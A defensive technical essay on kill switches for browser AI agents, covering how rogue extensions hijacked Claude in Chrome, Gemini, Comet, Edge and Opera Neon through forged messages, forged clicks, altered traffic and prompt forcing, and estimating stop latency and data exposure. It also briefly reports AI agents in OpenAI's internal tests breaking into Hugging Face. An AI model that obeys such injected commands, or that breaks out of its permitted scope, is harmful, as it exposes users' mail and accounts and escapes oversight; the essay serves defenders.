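# Kill switches for browser AI agents: stopping data reads driven by a rogue extension

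## Browser agents, extensions and what a kill switch does

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. It clicks, types, opens tabs and collects text, often inside accounts the user is already signed in to. A kill switch ends the agent's ability to read or act once a person or an automatic detector triggers it.

Browser extensions are small add-on programs that change how a browser works. Some are malicious from the start, and others become so after a sale, a hijacking or an update. If a rogue extension can give instructions to the browser's AI agent, it can have the agent read the user's mail, documents and calendar. An emergency stop therefore has to stop the agent from reading data as well as halt its visible activity, because an agent can copy the text of a page without moving the cursor.

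### The forms on offer in December 2026

Some agents are built into the browser. Chrome has one called auto browse, which Google first sold only with its most expensive AI plans. On 4 December, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India now have it too. In August, 9to5Mac listed Comet, Dia, Opera Neon and Aside among the smaller browsers with built-in AI. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, stopped working on 9 August.

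Other agents are themselves extensions. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome to paying customers. OpenAI offers a ChatGPT extension on all its plans, and it has about 7 million users, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. Since an upgrade in October, the ChatGPT extension can read and act on sites where the user is signed in, including Gmail and Salesforce.

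A remote agent works in a browser on the provider's computers. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser is one example. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes it as isolated from the user's tabs, cookies and passwords. The user signs in to sites inside the cloud browser, and the agent keeps working when the user's computer is off.

The forms overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic also put a browser inside their desktop apps. Quick Online Tips' *Claude Chrome Extension* explains that Anthropic's built-in browser keeps its own sign-ins, whereas the extension uses whatever accounts are open in its Chrome profile. Claude in Chrome itself now mixes forms, since a side-panel session on most plans runs in the cloud while acting on tabs in the local browser, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Where the agent's program runs and whose sign-ins it uses therefore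 both matter for a kill switch. A rogue extension is most dangerous where it shares a browser with the agent and the user's open accounts.

### Origins, extensions and permissions

When a user signs in to a mail site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a token that the browser attaches to later requests so that the server recognises the user. The browser may attach it even when a page from another site caused the request. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* points out that, without a rule to prevent this, any malicious website could read a visitor's Gmail.

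Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, so the http and https versions of a site count as two origins. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* describes the rule as generally allowing a page from one origin to send information to another, but not to read what comes back. Browsers reinforce this with site isolation, which runs each website's pages in a separate process.

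Extensions have powers that ordinary pages lack. *Site Isolation is Dead*, a study by Lee, Keum and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions with AI features, and found that they share a layout. A panel takes the user's instructions. A background script, which Chrome's documentation calls a service worker, runs apart from any web page and communicates with the AI model. Content scripts run inside web pages and can read and change them.

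According to Google's *Content scripts*, each content script has its own variables, but all of them share the page's content with the page. Two extensions with scripts in one page therefore work on the same text and buttons.

The parts of an extension communicate by sending messages. A website can also send messages to an extension if the developer has listed that site in the manifest, the file that declares what the extension may do. Other extensions can connect unless the manifest restricts them, but the receiving extension needs code that listens for them. Google's *Message passing* advises developers to assume that an attacker may have written any message from a content script.

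Host permissions determine which sites an extension can access, and with them it can inject scripts, read cookies and watch network traffic. The debugger permission is broader because, as Google notes, it lets an extension control the browser without any host permission. The debugger permission's install warning reads "Read and change all your data on all websites." Claude in Chrome requires this permission to click, type and take screenshots, and the separate scripting permission to read page text.

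### One request, from click to answer

Suppose the user asks the agent to "summarise my last five emails". *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, by the GitHub user sshh12 (2026), analyses the source code of Anthropic's extension as of March 2026 in enough detail to trace this request fairly exactly. Anthropic has since moved many sessions to its cloud, so the trace illustrates this type of agent rather than the current product.

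1. The user types the request in the side panel and sends it. In the common layout the panel passes it to the background script. In version 1.0.56 the panel ran the task itself. The path by which a command reaches the agent is its control channel, and an agent can have several: Anthropic's desktop app could drive the same extension, and scheduled tasks start with no click at all.
2. The extension sends the request to the model on the provider's servers, along with a list of tools and the addresses and titles of the tabs in the session. No email text has left the computer yet. The tab titles have, and a webmail tab often shows the account's address in its title.
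3. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "open this address" or "return the text of this tab". The model has no direct contact with the page, and only the extension's code can carry out the call.
4. The extension checks permission. The check used the site's domain and the identifier of the tool call, and it led to one of three results: run the tool, ask the user, or return an error.
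5. The browser loads the mail page with the user's cookie, and the extension injects a script that collects the text, up to 50,000 characters by default. When the script returns that text to the extension, the content of the emails leaves the page for the first time.
6. The extension sends the text to the model as the result of the tool call. Here the content of the emails first leaves the computer.
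7. The model either calls another tool, which repeats the cycle, or writes the summary, which the panel displays.

Reading five emails usually takes the agent more than one cycle. If it reads the inbox list and then opens each message, email text passes from page to extension to provider six times, and a stop that arrives halfway through still protects the unopened messages. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* treats the websites, the agent's local conversation and the provider's servers as separate trust zones, and warns that data sent to the provider is entirely out of the user's control. Before the text reaches the provider, it is held briefly in the extension's memory, where local code can still discard it.

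Some tools read a page as a step in another task. Version 1.0.56 of the extension had a tool for finding an element on a page, such as a login button, from a plain-language description. The extension did this, sshh12 found, by extracting a text outline of the whole page and sending it to a second model, which picked out the matches. A kill switch that blocked only the tools with "read" in their names would miss this one.

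### The confused deputy

The same-origin policy restricts code that belongs to web pages, but the agent's code belongs to an extension or to the browser. The agent has to work across sites because some of its tasks would be impossible within one origin. Lee and colleagues give the example of BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, which takes a news article from one tab, has a model summarise it and sends the summary through Gmail in another.

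This freedom lets a compromised agent undo the separation. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, written for Google's Chrome security team, Parker (2025) called the result of leaving such an agent unrestricted "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Trail of Bits found that the agents it tested reused the user's cookies automatically, and recommended running their tools in a separate browsing context without those cookies. That would remove most of the danger but, as Trail of Bits concedes, also much of the reason for having an agent in one's own browser.

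Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it uses its real authority on behalf of the wrong caller. Lee and colleagues apply the term to agents that take orders from a compromised web page, and it applies equally well to agents that take orders from a rogue extension. The extension may have no permission to open the user's mail, but the agent does, and the mail server receives a valid cookie from the user's own browser. The permission check in the trace above would not have caught the problem, because its inputs were the site and the tool call, not the identity of whoever gave the command. The next section describes attacks on this weakness that researchers demonstrated in 2026.

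### Four stages of a stop

Stopping an agent takes four stages: detecting the problem, deciding to stop the agent, delivering the stop command to a component that can act on it, and enforcing the command there. Suppose a rogue extension has issued the email request and the agent has read two of the five messages.

Detection might come from a user who notices a group of tabs they did not open, or from software that flags a command from an unexpected sender. The decision to stop the agent may rest with the user, an employer's security staff or a fixed rule, and a false alarm ends legitimate work. Delivery of the stop command may happen within one browser or across the internet to a cloud session. Enforcement happens when code blocks the next read, regardless of the model's output. Data can keep leaking until enforcement is complete, so the total delay, or stop latency, largely determines how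 much is lost.

A stop can succeed at the first three stages and still fail at enforcement. Chrome shows a bar at the top of the window while an extension controls a tab through the debugger, and Google's *chrome.debugger* lists cancellation by the user as one reason a debugging session can end. In version 1.0.56, clicks and screenshots depended on the debugger, but page text came through the scripting permission. Cancelling the debugger would not by itself have cut off access to page text, but the agent would have appeared to stop because the cursor no longer moved.

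A pause is one of several controls that resemble a kill switch. It suspends the task but keeps the agent's access and the text it has collected, so that the task can resume. Chrome's agent has both a stop and a pause, which lets the user take over. A pause protects data only while it lasts, and only if it also suspends reads that have already begun.

An approval prompt asks the user about one action before it happens. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings. In the manual setting, Claude asks before each action. In the automatic setting, the default in the newer side panel, a safety check reviews each action and Claude asks the user only occasionally. In the third, "Skip all approvals", Claude does not ask and no automatic check reviews its actions. The last two are autonomous modes, in which the agent proceeds without the user approving each step. Prompts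 are useful against a rogue command if the user is present and realises that the request is not their own. But someone who has chosen "always allow" for their mail site may see no prompt when the agent reads their mail there.

A gate checks every read before allowing it, with or without an alarm. In Google's design for Chrome, a gating function shielded from untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant to the task, and the browser can withhold data from all others before the model receives it. Parker acknowledged that the first release was simpler and tracked only the origins where the agent may both read and act. A gate can still allow a bad read if the origin looks relevant, as a mail site does when the command is to summarise mail. Gates and kill switches combine well, because the simplest way to enforce a stop is to set an existing gate to refuse every read.

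The switch is meant to stop the system from releasing any more private data to the agent or its caller. In the example, the agent must not read the third message after the stop. If a script has already collected that message but the agent's extension has not yet sent it on, the extension must discard the text. The system must also withhold any summary of the first two messages from the rogue extension, even though the agent read them before anyone raised the alarm. The switch cannot recover what the caller has already received, and text already on the provider's servers stays there until someone deletes it.

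## How a rogue extension makes an agent read private data

In 2026, security researchers found several ways for a rogue extension to turn a browser agent into a confused deputy that obeys the extension's requests. In some attacks, the extension forges a message or a click on a web page from which the agent's software accepts requests. In others, it changes the network traffic that delivers the vendor's own page. An extension can also read the user's mail page directly, without using the agent.

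A designer can map each attack by recording what the extension needs beforehand, which component accepts the false command, whether the command passes through the AI model, and how the private data reaches the attacker. Blocking the model's tool calls will not stop a command that bypasses the model. Some attackers depend on the agent to send the data out, usually by email. In those cases, stopping the agent after it has read the mail can still keep the mail from the attacker.

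The attacks on agents described here are researchers' demonstrations, but the extensions that read Gmail without an agent come from a real campaign that researchers discovered.

### Forged messages: ClaudeBleed

In April 2026, the browser-security company LayerX used another extension to take control of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, through a flaw that became known as ClaudeBleed. The manifest of Claude in Chrome allowed pages on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, to send messages to the extension. A page can run scripts from several authors, but the extension checked only which site a message came from, so it accepted messages from any script running on claude.ai.

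LayerX built a small extension with a content script for claude.ai. Chrome lets a developer run such a script as part of the page itself, in what it calls the main world. From there, the script's messages looked the same as the website's own. LayerX then found a type of message that could carry an instruction. Anthropic had written it for onboarding new users, and Anthropic's extension passed any text in the message to Claude as a prompt.

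LayerX describes its extension as having zero permissions because the manifest requested no special ones, but it still had to declare a script for claude.ai. An employer would therefore catch the extension by checking for scripts on the agent vendor's site, but not by screening permission lists. The attack requires no clicks from the user, but it does need Claude in Chrome in the same browser, a claude.ai page for the script to run in, and active logins to the accounts the attacker wants.

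In one LayerX demonstration, Claude summarised the last five emails in the inbox, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. In others, it took source code from a private GitHub repository, shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and sent an email on the attacker's behalf. The attacker needed the outgoing email to get the summary, because a script on claude.ai could not see into the side panel where Claude worked. LayerX therefore had to judge its success from side effects, such as an email arriving. A kill switch that stopped the agent after it read the fifth email but before it sent the summary would have kept the data from the attacker. Because the agent deleted the sent message, a user cannot count on the Sent folder to reveal the theft.

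Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the rogue extension answered in the user's place. It repeated "Yes, proceed" until the confirmation went through, even where Claude had asked for a more specific reply. LayerX concluded that the system did not firmly tie an approval to the action it was meant to cover.

Claude consistently refused to share an organisation's Drive files with outsiders until LayerX altered the Drive page. LayerX removed words such as "private" and renamed the "Share" button "Request feedback", and Claude then clicked the button when told to. This requires wider access than the basic attack because it needs a script on the Drive page as well as the one on claude.ai.

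Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the message handler, the code that received the prompt. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the handler but required the user's approval in the side panel before Claude navigated, interacted with a page or summarised one at an outside caller's request. This hindered the attack because a script on claude.ai cannot click inside the side panel, which belongs to Anthropic's extension.

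LayerX found two ways around the fix, within three hours according to AI Central's *Open Sesame*. At the time, Claude in Chrome had an autonomous mode, "Act without asking", in which the new prompts did not protect the user. The rogue extension could also detect whether this mode was on. For users who had kept approvals on, LayerX exploited the way the side panel started up to open a second session, in which the agent could read mail without asking for approval.

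Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes an earlier problem with the same message channel, when the extension accepted prompts from any page on any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted third-party CAPTCHA software with a flaw that could let an ordinary website send prompts to Claude without a rogue extension. A map of the control channel must therefore include every subdomain and third-party script that can reach the agent, as well as the vendor's main page. LayerX recommended that the extension authenticate whoever sends a message instead of relying on the site's address.

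### Forged clicks: the Manifold finding

In May, Anthropic further restricted this channel so that a page could no longer send Claude its own text and could only name one of nine tasks whose prompts Anthropic had written into the extension. Three were practice exercises for new users, and three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc with its comments, and Google Calendar. In July, the security news site The Hacker News reported that, according to the company Manifold Security, a rogue extension could still start any of the nine tasks.

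A content script in Anthropic's extension waited on claude.ai for a click on a particular onboarding button. It then read the task's name from the button and opened the side panel with the matching prompt. Browsers label every click event to show whether it came from a user or a script, but Anthropic's code never checked the label. Another extension with a script on claude.ai could therefore create its own button, attach the name of the Gmail task and generate the click.

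Unlike in ClaudeBleed, the rogue extension here never sends Anthropic's extension a message. It fakes a click on the page, which makes Anthropic's own content script send the message. Checking the sender at the side panel would not catch this, because the sender is legitimate.

Manifold demonstrated the trigger by pasting six lines of code into the browser's developer console on claude.ai. The log recorded the click as script-generated, but the extension acted on it. The Hacker News then unpacked version 1.0.80, searched all 90 of its JavaScript bundles and confirmed that the check was missing. The evidence for the forged trigger is therefore strong, but The Hacker News does not describe a complete theft in which a rogue extension started the Gmail task and obtained the text.

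The attacker would need another step to get the text out. They can choose among nine prompts but cannot add "and send the result to this address". The answer appears in the side panel, which page scripts cannot see, as LayerX had already found. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* warns more broadly that a rogue extension could have Claude send emails or manipulate documents. The fixed prompts support a narrower claim, at least for the three tasks that read mail, documents and calendars. An attacker might try to extract the text by emailing the victim hidden instructions for Claude to find during the task, but this second attack could also fail. Even without it, a forged task sends private text to the agent and its provider without the user's request, and a kill switch should be able to stop that too.

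Manifold rated the flaw's severity on the 0-to-10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as 7.7 ("High") with approvals on and 9.6 ("Critical") in "Act without asking" mode. With approvals on, the side panel opens with the prompt loaded, and Claude reads nothing until the user clicks an approval box. Malwarebytes notes that the user may see only a normal-looking Claude interaction, so the box gives little reason for suspicion. In "Act without asking" mode, the same task runs without an approval box. The attack worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable because the fault was in Claude's extension.

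Manifold also reported that the side panel read its permission mode from its own URL. If the URL contained a certain parameter, the panel started in a mode that skipped every permission check. A red banner warned the user, but only once the session was running. Only Anthropic's extension could construct that URL, so a rogue extension could not exploit the weakness directly in version 1.0.80. If another flaw exposed the weakness, the forged click would no longer need the user's approval in any mode.

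Manifold reported both problems on 21 May against version 1.0.72. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It treated the forged click as part of the ClaudeBleed problem, which it described as open "pending a complete fix". It argued that the address parameter was set only for tasks the user had already told the extension to run unattended. Anthropic marked its internal ClaudeBleed report resolved before 9 June, yet on 7 July Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, and there was still no patch on 14 July. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* also reported that both flaws could still be exploited in version 1.0.80.

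Manifold's two scores do not cover the automatic setting that is now the default in Anthropic's newer side panel. In that setting, protection against a forged Gmail task depends on whether the safety check can detect that an ordinary-looking request did not come from the user. Until someone repeats the test on a current version, a designer should not assume that the July result is out of date.

### Altered traffic: commands sent straight to the browser

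Several agents take commands from a page on the vendor's website. According to the company Forever Security, as reported in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), the agent has a "body" in the browser, which can see the screen, open files and take actions, and a "brain" on the vendor's servers. The body accepts commands only through a trusted page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome or perplexity.ai for Comet. An extension that can put its own code into that page can command the body.

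A rogue extension can use Chromium's declarativeNetRequest feature, which lets extensions supply rules for blocking or changing web requests and responses. Chrome, Edge and many other browsers are built on Chromium. Ad blockers use the feature legitimately, so a request for this permission does not look strange.

Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, described how this feature exposed the Gemini panel in Chrome (CVE-2026-0628). Chrome deliberately lets an extension change the Gemini site in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special powers. In the side panel, Chrome connects the same web app to functions that can read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone. The extension's rules also worked in the panel, so code that the extension placed there gained those powers.

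According to Clubic, a French technology site, the extension then weakened the Gemini app's protections and diverted one of the scripts the app loaded, so that the researchers' code ran inside the app. That code sent Chrome the commands Gemini would normally send. Chrome carried them out, opening pages and local files, returning their contents, reading PDFs and taking screenshots.

The AI model had no part in this attack. Forever Security's list of what each attack could do has "No" under controlling the AI agent in Chrome. Telling the model to stop or blocking its tool calls would have changed nothing, because the commands came from the injected code. That code also received the results directly, without needing an agent to email them, so every completed read gave the attacker data immediately. To interrupt this attack, a kill switch has to act inside the browser, where Chrome carries out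 the panel's commands.

The main risk to mail was from screenshots. Unit 42 could capture any tab that showed a site over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that webmail uses, including a tab with an open message. The user had to click a button to open the Gemini panel, but the attack needed no further action from them. Unit 42 also started the camera and microphone without asking for consent and made the panel display a phishing page. Any stop button in the same panel would be equally open to tampering, which is a reason to put it elsewhere in the browser.

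Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026 with Chrome 143.0.7499.192. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it 8.8. According to The Hacker News, researcher Gal Weizman of Forever Security first described it publicly in March, under the name GlicJack.

### Altered traffic: prompts forced through the agent

In September 2026 Weizman published BragJack, which included the Chrome flaw and extended the idea to four other products: Perplexity's Comet browser, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In each of these four, the extension could steer the AI agent. The attacker's extension had to be running in the victim's browser already, with permission to change web pages and to use declarativeNetRequest.

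Weizman named the method used against the agents "prompt forcing". In an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and hopes the model will follow them. In prompt forcing, the rogue extension submits a complete prompt through the channel that carries the user's own requests. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) points out that the model's safeguards then never treat the attack as untrusted content. A filter that scans web pages for suspicious instructions would find nothing, because the mail and the mail site are both genuine.

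Comet's weak point was its list of trusted sites. According to the Russian security magazine Xakep, the built-in extension that runs Comet's agent accepted commands from several Perplexity domains, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. The test site normally redirected visitors to the main site, but the rogue extension removed the redirect, loaded the test page and put its own script there. In the demonstration, Comet's agent opened the five latest emails, summarised them and sent the summary to another address. As in LayerX's attack, the data reached the attacker only when the agent sent the email, so stopping the agent after it read the emails but before it sent the summary would have prevented the theft.

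Forever Security also reported that, through Comet, it could read any file on the computer, take screenshots and list the sites the user had visited. It is unclear from the published summaries whether each of these actions went through the model or straight to Comet's built-in extension. Defenders should plan for both, because stopping the model would end the email task but might leave the injected script able to request files.

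Edge divides its agent's work between two modes, Think and Do, and a prompt submitted in the wrong mode cannot lead to actions. Weizman bypassed this restriction by exploiting a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order of two nearly simultaneous events. The rogue extension forced its prompt in as the agent changed modes, then restored the agent's ability to act. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-55945, on 2 July in Edge 150.0.4078.48. A kill switch that works by changing a mode can have the same fault if a command gets through during the change.

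Another version of the technique worked against Opera Neon. In Claude in Chrome, according to Ankura, a trusted marketing page could pass prompts to the side panel. This was a third way into the product, in addition to the messages LayerX described and the clicks Manifold described, and fixing the onboarding button would not necessarily close it.

| Product | How the extension got in | Could it steer the agent? | Other access reported | Fix or response |
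|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Altered traffic to the Gemini panel | No | Local files, screenshots, camera, microphone | Fixed in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 |
| Comet | Trusted test site with weak protection | Yes | Local files, screenshots, browsing history | $7,000 bounty |
| Edge | Race between Think and Do modes | Yes | None | Fixed in Edge 150.0.4078.48 |
| Opera Neon | Variant of prompt forcing | Yes | None | $900 bounty |
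| Claude in Chrome | Trusted marketing page | Yes | None | $600 bounty |

Forever Security lists all five attacks as needing no clicks, but in Unit 42's account of the Chrome flaw, the user first opens the Gemini panel. The reports contain little about what a victim would see on screen. In the Comet demonstration, the agent opened the mailbox itself, so someone watching the browser might have noticed.

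Accounts of the patches differ. Ankura reported on 22 September that the vendors had patched the flaws, and Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* also says they were all fixed. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, credits only Google and Microsoft with patches and mentions bounties from the others. The Hacker News gives version numbers only for Chrome and Edge, and says the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are based on Forever Security's own account. An administrator can therefore verify only the Chrome and Edge fixes by version number. For the other three products, a security team would need confirmation from the vendor or its own test.

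The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these paths a kill switch should cover first. The Edge flaw scored only 4.2, yet it let an extension steer an agent that could act in the user's accounts. The Chrome flaw scored 8.8 and gave no control over the agent. Manifold's 9.6 applied to nine fixed tasks. The scores come from different organisations and measure a flaw's general severity, so they are little help in estimating how many emails an agent could read before somebody stopped it.

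### Extensions that read the mail page themselves

Some malicious extensions do not need an agent. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov described a campaign of 30 Chrome extensions with more than 260,000 users in total. They posed as AI assistants under names such as "Gemini AI Sidebar" and "ChatGPT Translate", and all shared the same code and servers. Several had a "Featured" label in the Chrome Web Store, which made them look more trustworthy.

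Each extension covered the current page with a full-screen frame that looked like the assistant's interface but loaded from a server the operators controlled. When the server sent a command, the extension extracted the text of the page in the active tab and sent it back. This worked on internal company pages and other pages behind a sign-in. The operators could change the frame's content at any time without submitting a new version of the extension for store review.

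Fifteen of the extensions had a separate content script for Gmail. The script started as soon as Gmail began to load and repeatedly copied the text of the open conversation, sometimes including drafts. When the user asked for an AI-written reply or a summary, the extension sent the email text to the operators' servers. The user saw the assistant work as promised and had no obvious sign that the text was going to someone other than the company whose name the extension used.

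A kill switch that stopped every AI agent in the browser would not have interrupted the copying, because the content script read Gmail directly from the page and the extension sent the text out over its own connection. The copying would have continued until someone disabled the extension or closed the page. Google had no browser flaw to patch, because the extensions used access that users had granted at installation. After one of the extensions disappeared from the Chrome Web Store, an identical copy appeared under a new name and identifier in less than two weeks.

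An agent adds more danger when the rogue extension has little access of its own. An extension with access to Gmail can already read whatever mail is on the page, so commanding an agent mostly saves it the work of opening messages. An extension that can only run a script on claude.ai has no such access, but ClaudeBleed let it read mail, documents and private code through the agent. An investigator who finds a rogue extension should check for both kinds of reading, because the extension may keep collecting data itself after the agent is stopped.

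Extensions with the access BragJack requires are already in circulation. 7AI's *CRXfiltrate* describes a group of extensions disguised as colour pickers, ad blockers and sound boosters. They request access to every website and use declarativeNetRequest to strip security headers, which sites use to limit what can run on their pages. The extensions' operators can then run their own code inside employees' signed-in sessions. This does not show that anyone has used the extensions against an AI agent, but they have the same two permissions that Weizman needed.

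While investigating malicious AI-assistant extensions, Microsoft found that agentic browsers had in some cases downloaded them automatically, without the user's explicit approval.

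## How fast the stop has to be

A kill switch needs a time budget, the longest delay its designer will accept between a bad command and the moment the agent stops reading. To set one, the designer needs to know how long a stop takes from start to finish, how much the agent can read in that time, and how soon it makes its first read. A stop that comes after the first read can only limit the loss.

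### Adding up the delay

Stop latency, or L, runs from the first illegitimate command to the moment after which the system releases no more data. It is the sum of four delays:

**L = detection + decision + delivery + draining**

The first three terms are how long each of the first three stages of a stop takes. Draining is the extra time until reads already under way finish or fail.

Software that checks for broken rules can detect them quickly. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system that limits the spread of faults among cooperating agents. It detected agents exceeding their permissions or time limits in a median of 136 to 200 milliseconds, and in 649 milliseconds at worst. These were not browser agents, and a forged request to summarise mail might not break any rule such a detector checks. A user could take minutes to notice an unfamiliar tab, or miss it.

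Deciding to stop an agent takes almost no time under a fixed rule, but it can take longer than every other step when people have to investigate. OpenAI rewrote its procedures after agents in its internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so if both limits are used in full, the stop comes an hour after detection. An alert may also not lead to a stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

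How quickly a stop command arrives depends on the system's load. In the main tests of Airlock, the system confirmed a stop a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert, and within 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs, but the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took at least about 2.3 seconds. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded the central coordinator by spreading 63 agents over 63 sites, its records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind events, so it was too late to intercept most of the harmful actions.

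Ordinary web infrastructure can be slower still. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* traces a stop that an operator sets as a configuration flag. The change takes about 200 milliseconds to reach the control service and 1 to 3 seconds to spread between regions. Cached copies expire after 30 to 60 seconds, the application may check for changes only once a minute, and a web client can add another 30 to 60 seconds. The upper figures total just over three minutes. All these figures are one engineer's estimates of typical settings, not measurements, but reviewers can look up the same settings in their own systems.

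Draining depends on how the agent's program is built. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes many test programs for screen-operating agents as step-synchronous, meaning they capture the screen, wait for the model to reply, and carry out the action before looking again. If such a program checks for a stop once per cycle, a command that arrives just after the check waits a whole step. Other programs report a stop too early. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks and found cases where a tool completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. L includes that extra time, even if the screen already shows the run as cancelled.

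### From seconds to reads

Expected exposure, N, is the number of reads the agent makes before the stop is complete. If r is the number of reads per second, then:

**N = r × L**

The formula assumes that the agent reads at a steady rate and that every read matters equally. An agent that works through a model and reads one page every 3 seconds will read 20 pages if the stop takes 60 seconds and 300 if it takes 15 minutes. Code that sends commands straight to the browser, as in the Chrome flaw that Unit 42 found, does not have to wait for a model. At an assumed 20 reads per second, it makes 1 read in 50 milliseconds, 40 in 2 seconds, 1,200 in 60 seconds and 18,000 in 15 minutes.

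Published measurements show roughly how realistic these rates are. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents on standard desktop tasks in *cua-speedrun*. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 took about 86 seconds and 14 batches of actions per task, or 6.1 seconds per batch. GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds but only 5.9 batches, or 15.3 seconds per batch. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of browser agents, puts a typical model step at 5 to 15 seconds. The timeline in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) shows 23 browser calls in 159 seconds, or about 7 seconds per call.

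One page every 3 seconds is therefore somewhat faster than these agents' usual pace. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.3 actions per batch, or 4.7 seconds per action. An agent that opened several messages in one batch could come close to the assumed rate.

Agents are also getting faster, so a time limit for the stop based on last year's agent may be several times too long. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) recorded an agent taking more than 40 minutes for 50 steps, or about 48 seconds per step. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) reports small models that needed only 0.24 to 0.41 seconds of computing per step on test websites. If pages loaded instantly, the fastest could make about four reads per second.

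Aggarwal and colleagues built a fast connection for sending direct commands from an agent to a desktop. They timed 80 clicks, key presses and typing commands, and each one returned a screenshot in under 50 milliseconds. Twenty reads per second is therefore plausible for text that is already on the screen. The usual software took 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per action, but two of those seconds were a deliberate pause to let the screen update. Designers can't rely on such a pause for protection, because an attacker's code can leave it out.

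Loading a new page takes longer than acting within one. *Rehearsed Multi-Agent Live Product Demonstrations with Real-Time Voice Question Answering* (2026) timed 147 scripted browser actions in a system for automated product demonstrations. Clicks and scrolls within a page took milliseconds, but opening pages and filling in forms on slow sites sometimes ran up to the time limit. An attacker who has to open each message as a new page is unlikely to keep up 20 reads per second for 15 minutes.

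Some agents fetch mail through the Gmail API instead of a web page. Google now allows each project 6,000 quota units per user per minute, and fetching a message uses 20, so a project can fetch up to 300 messages per user per minute, an average of 5 per second. The older limits, listed in Nylas' *Gmail Quota exceeded error / 429 response*, allowed 50 per second. Google's *Gmail API release notes* date the change to 1 May 2026, but Google let existing projects keep their earlier quotas for at least 60 days, so an administrator should check which limit applies.

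The average can understate a short burst, because the current quota is set per minute and a program might use much of it in the first few seconds. Fetching a whole conversation uses 40 quota units however many messages it contains, so reading a long conversation this way takes fewer units per message. None of these limits apply to an agent that reads Gmail's web page in the browser.

| Reading path | Reads per second | 50 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 60 seconds | 15 minutes |
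|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: agent using a model, one page every 3 seconds | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 20 | 300 |
| Assumed: direct commands | 20 | 1 | 40 | 1,200 | 18,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one read per 15.3-second batch | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 0.1 | 4 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5, one read per 6.1-second batch | 0.16 | under 0.01 | 0.3 | 10 | 147 |
| Fast small model, ignoring page loading | 4.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 250 | 3,750 |
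| Gmail API, current quota, average rate | 5 | 0.25 | 10 | 300 | 4,500 |
| Gmail API, older quota | 50 | 2.5 | 100 | 3,000 | 45,000 |

A value below 1 means the delay is shorter than the average gap between reads. The rows for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 convert the speed of general desktop work into reads, so they show the likely scale and are not measurements of mail theft.

### When one read is enough

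N is misleading when some reads reveal much more than others. An agent looking for mail will probably open the inbox first, and that page can show dozens of senders, subjects and opening lines. The version of Claude in Chrome that sshh12 analysed could collect 50,000 characters of page text in one read. Counting commands also understates the loss. In LayerX's demonstration, one instruction returned a summary of five emails.

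A single message can also give an attacker access to another account. The attacker requests a password reset there and has the agent read the code when it arrives in the victim's inbox. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* lists intercepted account resets among the results of attacks on browser agents. Those attacks used instructions planted in content such as emails and social-media comments, but a rogue extension that commands the agent can reach the same mailbox.

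A designer can allow for this by weighting reads instead of counting them. Suppose an agent would make 20 reads in a minute. The first shows an inbox with a reset code and has a weight of 100, and each of the others has a weight of 1. Stopping the agent after two reads prevents 90% of the reads but only 15% of the weighted loss. To prevent the rest, the stop would have to come before the first read.

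### The race to the first read

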